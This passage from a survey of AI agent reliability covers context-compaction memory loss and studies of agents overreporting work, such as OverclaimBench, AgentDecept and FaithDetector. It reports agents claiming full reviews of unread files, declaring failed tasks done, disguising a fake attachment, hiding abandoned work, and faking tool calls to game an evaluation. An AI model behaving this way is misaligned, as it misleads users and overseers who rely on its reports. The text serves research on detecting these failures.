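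Some of the benchmark's inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a dry heat wave, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. But the user might be traveling. The safest response here is to ask the user, though an agent that works with files can often check for itself.

### Why a summary has to guess

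A long session eventually outgrows the context, and most agents then shorten it by compaction. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how popular coding agents do this:

1. Before each request to the model, the application compares the length of the conversation so far with a limit, such as 95% of the maximum context.
2. If the conversation is too long, the application replaces it with something shorter, usually a summary that a model writes.
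3. The agent continues from the shorter version. The next compaction summarizes that version together with whatever has happened since.

An error in the first summary can therefore pass into all the later ones. The application often keeps the full transcript on disk, but the agent no longer sees it. Writing a fresh summary from the transcript for every request would be too expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

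The model writes a summary before anyone knows what the agent will need next, so the summary may omit something important. Suppose a history contains n unrelated yes-or-no facts, any of which may matter later. There are 2ⁿ possible histories, so a summary that always leads to the right answer needs at least n bits. Tirmazi and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing the summary to a message that one person sends another before learning which question the recipient must answer. For a given set of questions and error rate, the shortest sufficient summary is as long as the shortest sufficient message.

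Real summaries can fall well short of this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context and told Anthropic's compaction service that the summary would be used only to check whether particular items were on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such checks, made far fewer errors in the same space. Few agents need to memorize 15,000 arbitrary items, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary sessions, but it shows that a summary can lose details even when the summarizer knows what kind of question to expect.

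Developers try to use instructions to steer what the model keeps. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, prompts the model to record the task, the relevant files, the changes made so far, and the commands run with their results. The model is also told to keep exact paths and error messages and to "discard chatter". None of these headings clearly covers a doubt the agent resolved or its reason for rejecting an approach.

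Summaries can also add false information. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), agents wrote summaries to hand work to a successor. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that the record contradicted, and 0.1–1.3% contained a permission that nobody had given. These are minimum figures, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that simple rules had flagged. An invented permission can lead an agent to take an action its user never approved, while an invented restriction may only waste effort.

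### What happens when a summary replaces the history?

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) compared the same agent at the same moments with and without a summary. The agent, based on MiniMax-M3, worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that it controlled through code. It could look up any lost information again, so it could recover from a bad summary.

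The first comparison used the last decision in a run, where the agent had originally ended the task. The researchers gave the model three versions of the context and sampled ten next actions for each. The table shows the results when the summary and the shortened history were each limited to about 2,000 tokens.

| Context | Ended the task | Ended it in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
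| Most recent messages only | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |

When the agent worked from a summary, it more often kept going after the work was done. Cutting off the older messages worked better, probably because it left the latest actions and results in their original form.

Next, the researchers measured how much summarizing recent messages weakened their influence on the model's next action. They sampled 24 next actions at each decision point and compared them with the actions the model chose when it had the full history. On a scale where 0 means the same mix of actions and 1 means no overlap, the difference was 0.149 when the model had an older summary plus the recent messages in full. It was 0.233 when a new summary covered those messages, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, the new summary preserved about 40% of the recent messages' effect.

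In the final experiment, the agent continued for up to five actions from each of 590 points where its history had been compacted into a summary. The first action after a summary failed more often, with about 11 extra errors per 100 actions. The agent also repeated more of its earlier calls. The experiments do not establish whether the summaries left out the necessary information, distorted it, or included it in a form the agent failed to use.

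Min and colleagues used these visible errors to improve the summarizing prompt. Their method, TRACE, generates several summaries at the same point and checks which one leads to the fewest failed or repeated actions. A model then rewrites the prompt to favor summaries like the better ones. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the agent completed 77.1% of tasks using the rewritten prompt and 71.4% using the best existing prompt. Without compaction, it completed 85.7%. With the same rewritten prompt, another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, improved even more, from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% with the full history.

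However, TRACE does not check for the most worrying errors. If a summary puts the wrong folder in the agent's context and the agent moves files there, every call may succeed, and TRACE will count no problem. Min and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss this kind of damage. They also tested it on only one benchmark, with limits far smaller than those of most coding agents.

### A decision that disappeared

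In a November 2026 case analysis, *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki describe a session in which a coding agent abandoned its plan after compaction. The user wanted text copied from a program called Pi to arrive without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function and decided to build one. Compaction occurred before it had written any code. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted.

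The researchers froze the session just before the compaction and reran it many times. The table shows how often the agent kept to its original plan.

| Method | What the agent has afterwards | Kept the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | The full history | 15 of 15 |
| transparent-compact-pi | Its own messages and the user's in full, with short labels for its tool calls | 24 of 35 |
| Pi's default | A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
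| pi-vcc | A digest, with more detail for recent events | 12 of 35 |

Most of the agents that abandoned the original plan did so because they had come to believe it was impossible. Abandoning it was not always a mistake, since a separate command for copying clean text could also be reasonable.

The agent had considered and resolved this doubt before the compaction, but it did so in private reasoning, which Pi does not show to the model that writes the summary. Of the 35 default summaries, 26 contained a flat statement that the plan could not work. Some agents then treated the statement as their own discovery, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that appeared only in the summary. The summary's verdict still had no clear link to the outcome with this model, because several agents reread the code and rejected the verdict. GPT-6.1 Terra did worse with default summaries and abandoned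 the plan in all 20 runs.

Rereading the code did not always help either. Among agents that reread the crucial file after compaction, those that had already mentioned the plan kept it in 65 of 76 cases, while those that had not mentioned it kept it in only 38 of 86. After reading the same lines of code, some agents concluded that the plan would work and others that it would not.

### Does it help to tell the agent that its memory is incomplete?

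The most successful method in that study, transparent-compact-pi, also adds a notice that lists what kinds of information are missing, describes the remaining statements as earlier claims that need checking, and explains how to search the full history. The agent kept its plan in 24 of 35 runs with the notice and related hints, and in 20 of 35 without them. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the test was large enough to detect only a big effect.

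The notice did change what the agents looked for. They searched the history 37 times with the notice and 37 times without it. Eight of the searches with the notice were for earlier designs or decisions, compared with none of the searches without it. Six of those eight returned the original plan. Five of the agents that received the plan adopted it at once and kept to it, but the sixth had already settled on a different approach.

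Claude Code displays a similar notice. According to Woolford and Suzuki, it includes a warning that the summary may be out of date and the location of the full transcript, but also an instruction to continue "as if the break never happened". They did not test this wording, so its effect is unknown. Their evidence comes from a single session, and Woolford designed transparent-compact-pi, but they registered their predictions in advance and had the results scored blind.

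### When an agent trusts its own wrong diagnosis

In a method called Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes down what went wrong, then reads the note before its next attempt. The note helps only if the diagnosis is right. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old Reflexion logs and found what they call memory confabulation, in which an agent repeats the same false diagnosis again and again.

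The logs came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. To find agents that were stuck, Dixit and colleagues calculated the share of notes, after the first, that were near-copies of an earlier one:

RRR = (later notes at least 85% similar to an earlier note) / (all notes − 1)

Of the 50 environments in which the agent failed at least once, 16 had a score of 0.5 or more. The agent wrote 121 notes in these environments, and none named the object the task was about. In the most extreme case, the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The correct instructions appeared at the start of every attempt, but the agent followed its notes instead.

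To see whether the notes were causing the failures, the researchers deleted them before each attempt. The agent then completed two of the 16 tasks on the first try. With the notes, one had taken seven attempts and the other eight. The agent failed the other 14 tasks even without notes, so bad memories were not its only problem.

The researchers' remedy uses a program to do part of the diagnosis for the agent. The program searches the trace for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, then lists them in the prompt for the next note. The share of notes that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. The 86% may also overstate the method's benefit, because the new prompt restates the task, and a model can copy the object's name from there without understanding the failure.

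The comparison also leaves the remedy's benefit unclear because Dixit and colleagues count none of the 16 tasks as solved in the original runs, yet report that these tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve. GPT-4o mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its notes without any help, but it solved only two of the tasks.

Four programming problems showed the same pattern in a milder form. In one, the agent had to write a search that narrows down the zero of a function. It wrote nine notes blaming the code for not updating the search limits, but never identified an input that made the program run forever. When the researchers supplied the failing test and its error message, the agent still solved two of the four problems.

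### When a tool contradicts what the model knows

A model has knowledge from training as well as its context and notes. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this knowledge conflicts with a tool's result. They asked models 542 factual questions without tools, then asked again with a tool result that was either correct or plausibly wrong.

The four instruction-tuned models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, usually gave the tool's answer, even when it was wrong. When a model's own answer was right and the tool's was wrong, the model kept its answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. It gave the tool's answer in 86.0–93.1% of cases when only the tool was right, and in 78.4–86.0% when both were wrong. Two people read 120 responses that involved an incorrect tool result and found none that mentioned a disagreement.

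For most facts about state, it is sensible for an agent to trust a tool over what it learned in training, because training data can't show what a particular file contains today. But a tool can return an old copy or look up the wrong item. A coding agent might know a library's default setting, receive a wrong value from a documentation search, and write that value into a program without expressing doubt. Varlamov and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model kept its correct answer in only 21% of cases when a tool contradicted it. They tested no proprietary models, so the leading agents may behave differently.

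Telling the model to be suspicious has drawbacks. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge which source was more likely to be right, it kept its correct answers 32 percentage points more often, but it accepted correct tool results 9 points less often. It also became 54 points less likely to withhold an answer after an explicit tool error.

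## How often do agents report work they did not do?

An agent usually ends a job by reporting what it did. Few users follow every step, so the report is often all they read before accepting the work. A later session may start from the report, and an agent that manages other agents may receive little else from them. A false report can therefore do the same damage as a false memory, as in the earlier `archive` example.

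Such false reports are easier to count than many other hallucinations because a program can check whether the claimed action appears in the trace without judging the quality of the work.

### Reviews of files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a test called OverclaimBench. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a large set of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted a few defects in each set.

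| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the setup of a company's cloud systems | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next few weeks of work | 519 | 3 |

The tasks are long but possible, since no tool is broken and the files for each task fit into the context of every proprietary model tested. Twelve models attempted each of the five tasks 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The prompt asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

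The rule for counting a file as touched is lenient. A file counts if a tool result showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. A search that returns such a line is enough, and files read by a subagent (a helper that does part of the job for the main agent) also count.

Even so, agents touched every file in only 366 runs. For the other 774, a judge model compared the report with the list of untouched files. It found that 409 reports claimed full coverage, 213 did not mention the gap, and 152 admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading:

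(409 + 213) / 774 = 622 / 774 = 80.4%

Misleading reports made up 54.6% of all 1,140 runs. The table gives the number of runs for each model.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed full coverage | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
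| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

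In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

The 409 explicit claims are stronger evidence than the 213 omissions, because some of the reports with omissions contain only true statements. For example, GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had looked inside only 136 of them. Counting only explicit claims gives a rate of 52.8% among incomplete reviews.

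The judge gave the same verdict in all eight repeats for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. The tasks may not represent ordinary work well, which is a bigger uncertainty. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews.

### What the false claims hide

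The planted defects show what a user loses by trusting such a report.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Did not mention the gap | 42.0% |
| Claimed full coverage falsely | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file, mostly because of the files they left unread. Agents that admitted a gap in coverage missed even more, partly because many of those runs came from the proof task, whose defects were the hardest to spot. However, their users knew that more review was needed.

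Even when an agent had seen all the relevant lines, it reported the defect only 83.2% of the time. In some of the failures on the proof task, the agent restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognized a familiar proof and described the version it expected. OverclaimBench does not count this as an overclaim, because the agent had opened the file.

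### Do subagents help?

Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models 1,200 more times, forbidding subagents in half the runs and requiring them in the other half.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Reported planted defects | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

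With delegation, more reviews were complete and fewer users would have received a misleading report. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the report almost never included a warning.

The main agent may have had no information about the gap, because it often receives only its subagents' reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The main agent's false state belief then comes from a subagent's overclaim.

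### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues studied agents' reports on ordinary work instead of a test. They sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations with coding agents that developers chose to log and publish, and ended up with 435 work reports, one per session.

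One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They labeled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records supported. They did not label a claim unfaithful just because a test was absent. By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. The true share could be higher because the researchers left claims unresolved when evidence was missing.

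To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they examined 339 other claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Some claims fall into more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent tests a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and says it should start normally. It hangs on the user's next attempt |
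| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent adds four to-do files to the existing six and reports a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent says a tool prints no completion message in trial runs. The user produces a trial run with the message |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent says its fix is part of a set of changes that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

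Most of these agents had done real work and then overstated it. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken or what a particular action had changed. In another 110, the agent wrongly said that something was complete, which is closer to the false claims in OverclaimBench. The 37% figure is therefore not the share of reports that describe invented work.

Correcting a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6), which excludes the user's own working time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. These cases include only errors that somebody noticed, and a false claim that nobody challenges could do far more harm.

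### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues turned their four categories into a checking tool called FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the records that preceded it, lists the claims it can check, and returns a verdict on each with supporting evidence. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and asked it in a single request to find any unfaithful claims.

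They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1, unfaithful claims | F1, faithful claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 88.91% | 97.21% | 93.06% |
| Single request | 78.75% | 59.71% | 67.92% | 92.93% | 80.42% |

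F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so FaithDetector scores (88.91 + 97.21) / 2 = 93.06. The gain in recall matters most in practice, because the simple request missed two of every five unfaithful claims.

The score may be somewhat inflated, since the labels could share errors with the detector, as Yang and colleagues warn. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

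### Successes that never happened

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent fails a task but tells the user it is done. In one example, an airline agent confirms a changed reservation and a $686 refund, but the database has no record of either.

The main data come from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. Eight models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani labeled the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases that announce success or admit failure. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they checked.

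False success accounted for 616 of the failures (35.6%), or about 6% of all runs. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to conclude in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking. The share was 45–48% in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. This independent check may discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks also differ in other ways and contain only 15 false successes.

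Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld's simulated apps, where some agents record either "success" or "fail" at the end of a run. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. The figure excludes failed runs with no record, and the agents used older models such as GPT-4o.

Developers often use a second model as a judge to decide whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench with several prompts and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64.

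Confident closing language misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with phrases such as "has been successfully cancelled" 0.27 to 0.36 points less likely to have failed than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. But this wasn't the only cause of their errors, since removing the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and judges also did badly on AppWorld, where there was no closing message. There, they seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success.

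A simple classifier based on word patterns did better than the judges. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa.

FaithDetector's results suggest that language models can do this job under better conditions. FaithDetector used a newer model and checked claims one at a time, whereas Advani's judges gave one verdict on a whole run. The two studies used different data, so comparing them does not show which change mattered more.

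### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They reported 6,623 failures in 23 categories. "Execution misrepresentation", in which an agent gives a false account of its actions, was the fourth most common category, with 679 cases (10.3%). In one case, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one.

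People post about failures they notice and find annoying, so the 10.3% figure does not measure how often agents overclaim. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who placed execution misrepresentation among the failures that are both severe and hard to notice, so the Reddit count probably misses many cases.

### Hallucination, training or deception?

Advani writes that false success can be viewed as hallucination about task completion. But Smyth and colleagues separate the two, judging a hallucination against the model's input or facts about the world, and an overclaim against the agent's own tool records.

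That distinction is hard to maintain, because an agent's tool records are part of its input. MIRAGE-Bench counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the interaction history. There is still a practical difference, because a trace has no entry showing that the agent did *not* open a file. The agent has to notice that something is missing, and a model could get this wrong without intending to mislead anyone.

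Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it. If these false claims were honest miscounts, they should be more common among agents that had read nearly everything. The result suggests that many agents make the claim without checking the record of what they have read.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce such a habit. In specification gaming, graders cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it, so training rewards the report. In goal misgeneralization, the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports. It learns to announce completion, and the fault appears only when a later task is long and tedious. They tested neither explanation, but Advani's results make the first plausible, since a grader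 that treats confident language as evidence of success would reward such reports.

In April 2025 the research organization Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. Smyth and colleagues cite it as confirming that models claim actions they never took. One post from the time, *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, quotes a user who complained that the model tried to sneak fabricated information into email drafts. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, so either this training did not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious, or the grading was not the only cause.

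### Evidence of deception

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines "deception" as a report that materially misleads the user, whatever the model intended. The researchers created 477 versions of 257 AppWorld tasks, adding some pressure such as a corrupted file, a limit on searches or a message from someone claiming authority. A model judged each report against the execution record.

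The rate of deceptive reports ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 15.0%. In one task, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original attachment's name, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the label. This run scored higher on the task than one in which the agent admitted the problem, and rewards like this could teach a model to overclaim.

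Most of the evidence does not establish that a model knew its report was false. Of the 414 deceptive reports whose type the judges agreed on, 343 were explicit false statements. The judges needed only a claim and a record that contradicted it to assign that type, so an honest mistake would also qualify. The 69 cases of concealment are stronger evidence, because the judges had to find that the agent had already learned the fact it left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, added songs to a playlist but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future use. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions.

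Claude Opus 5 gave no deceptive reports in 472 judged runs of AgentDecept, yet it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The tests differ in many ways, but one possible explanation is that a model may be honest about errors it meets and still be careless about reporting work it skipped. AgentDecept often confronts the agent with a visible obstacle, whereas in OverclaimBench the agent simply stops reading.

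The best evidence of deliberate falsification comes from an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to read those transcripts, which makes this quite different from a coding agent reporting "all files" when the truth is "most files".

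### What developers measure

Companies now track false reports themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behavior in its card for GPT-5.6. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites the Anthropic card's 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

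This is a large improvement on one test, but it does not carry over to every kind of report. Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Honesty can also get worse in a later model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows are false, although Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

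### How to tell the explanations apart

It would be useful to pause an agent just before it writes its report and ask which files it has opened. If it listed only the files it had opened but then reported reading every file, a false memory could not explain the claim. If it listed files it had never opened, the report would look more like a hallucination.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report when it breaks instructions or takes unintended shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for five hallucination tests. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it could usually identify its own fabrications when asked. But in another 11% of cases it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened, so more than a fifth of its confessions were false.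 Some of the accurate confessions may have been guesses that this kind of question tends to produce hallucinations.

A developer could test the training explanation by training two copies of a model on the same long tasks, grading one on its final report alone and the other on its trace as well. If overclaims rose only in the first copy, the reward would be the likely cause. A third copy, trained only on tasks short enough to finish, would test goal misgeneralization, because it would never have earned a reward for a false report.

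An agent that overclaims on purpose would probably do so less when it expected the user to check the trace, while an agent that had lost track of its work would make the same mistake either way. A drop in overclaiming would not be conclusive evidence of deception, however, because a warning about checks might also prompt the agent to review its own records.

A model's written reasoning can help, but it does not reliably show what the model knows. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal signals of concealment were active during some forbidden actions even when the written reasoning showed no sign of it. Similar measurements of an agent's own internal activity during an ordinary overclaim would be valuable. Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained probes that recognized false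 reports well (AUROC 0.979), but the probes read the internal activity of a different model as it processed the finished transcripts. They can therefore detect that a report conflicts with the record, but not whether the agent that wrote it knew.

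## How can a hallucinated action be detected?

In the earlier `archive` example, the software rejected the invented call at once, but it carried out all three harmful file moves. The errors a check can catch depend on the information available to it. Before an action runs, a check can use the call, the tool list, the context and, in some detectors, the model's internal activity. After the action, it can also use the result and the files or records that changed.

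### Checking the call before it runs

The simplest check compares a call with the agent's tool list. Suppose an online shop gives its agent a tool, `refund_order`, that takes a `customer_id`, written as C followed by four digits, and a numeric `amount`. The agent also has `run_command`, which takes a single piece of text. Customer C1042 asks for a $40 refund.

| Call | Result of the check |
|---|---|
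| `issue_refund(customer_id="C1042", amount=40)` | Rejected, because no tool has this name |
| `refund_order(client="C1042", amount=40)` | Rejected, because `customer_id` is missing |
| `refund_order(customer_id="C1042", amount="forty")` | Rejected, because the amount is not a number |
| `refund_order(customer_id="C7316", amount=40)` | Accepted, although the agent made up the customer number |
| `run_command("shop issue-refund C1042 40")` | Accepted, although the shop's software has no `issue-refund` command |

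This check is fast and raises almost no false alarms if the tool list is current. It can't detect the invented name in the last call because the name is inside a text argument, and the schema accepts any text there. It misses an invented address in a web request for the same reason. For code, static analysis can look for invented functions, with the gaps described earlier.

The shop could also look up each customer number before paying. That would catch a number that belongs to nobody, but C7316 might belong to a real customer, who would then receive the money. A better check would compare the number with the account of the person making the request.

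Checking the format of an agent's commands catches only some hallucinated values. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested agents that write their own commands to operate copies of office services. GPT-OSS-120B tried to create a high-priority task in the project tracker Linear and gave the priority as `HIGH`, which the service rejected because it requires a whole number. The model then guessed 3, which has the right format, but the number for high priority is 2. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash opened a Slack conversation with the ID `DUPUX56JRI2`, then made up and used a different ID, `D01L06A7W3N`. The invented ID looks like a real one, and the service rejected it only because no such conversation existed.

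### Reading the model's internal activity

A call that looks valid may still leave signs of trouble in the model's hidden states, as a conflict over tool names does. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, built a detector that uses them:

1. The model writes a tool call as usual.
2. The software takes the final layer's hidden states at the start of the tool name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket.
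3. A small neural network converts these numbers into a probability that the call is wrong.
4. If the probability is above a threshold, the software can block the call, ask the user or have the model try again.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three models, using tasks that had a reference call, such as loan and carbon footprint calculations. They labeled a call as hallucinated if its tool name or arguments differed from the reference. The calls labeled as hallucinated therefore include ordinary mistakes, and perhaps some correct calls that differ from the reference only in form.

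The table shows the results. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm.

| Model | Share of calls that were wrong | Detector's accuracy | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls flagged | Accuracy with no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 53% | 3% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 73% | 61% | 18% | 57% |
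| Qwen 7B | 17% | 74% | 62% | 24% | 83% |

For Qwen 7B, the detector was less accurate than flagging nothing, because it raised more false alarms than it caught errors. The results may also be too favorable. Healy and colleagues describe setting aside a fifth of the calls for testing, but the figures for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B cover all 2,411 calls collected for each model, which would include the training examples.

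Healy and colleagues compared their detector with two methods that run the agent three times and check whether its calls agree. Both methods were about 94–95% accurate for every model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the two methods caught 79% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms. Healy and colleagues report a higher rate, 86%, for their own detector on this model, but that figure averages over correct and wrong calls, and the detector caught 53% of the wrong ones.

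The internal detector needs less computation than repeated runs because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Comparing repeated runs also misses mistakes that the model makes every time, and many invented package names do recur in every run.

Another cheap signal is how probable the model found its own words. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses this as a baseline for a probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the call. The measure is called perplexity:

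PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(t))

Here T is the number of tokens in the call, and p(t) is the probability that the model gave to token t. If the model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.1, the perplexity rises to 1.92. A high value suggests uncertainty about the call. But a model with a strong tool-use tendency may give a high probability to a tool name that does not exist, in which case perplexity would not reveal the error.

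### Does the detector read the plan or the topic?

A detector might perform well by recognizing which kinds of request tend to go wrong, without using any information about the particular call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) gives reason to worry about this. The researchers represented each tool as a list of numbers, then predicted the tool for a new request by finding the list closest to the model's hidden state. A separate text model given only the request predicted the tool about as well.

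The method also found the right tool for base versions of Gemma and Llama, which had no instruction training and were poor at writing the calls. The hidden state may therefore reflect the topic of a request more than the call the model is about to make.

A stricter test shuffles the tool list, which can change the model's choice of tool while the request stays the same. If a method reads the model's plan, its output should change with that choice. The method failed this test for every model at the layers where it otherwise worked best.

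A detector that relies on topics could fail when a developer adds or renames tools. Healy and colleagues did not compare their detector with a classifier given only the request, and they leave tests on new tools to future work. Qi and colleagues' conflict probes look safer in this respect because they did not work without the tool list.

### Detecting a false report before the agent sends it

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states to detect reports that falsely claim or imply success. At each step, a probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the input. It calculates a risk score by combining the state from the first step, which contains the original task, with an average of two or three recent steps and the current one. It can therefore raise an alarm before the agent writes its report.

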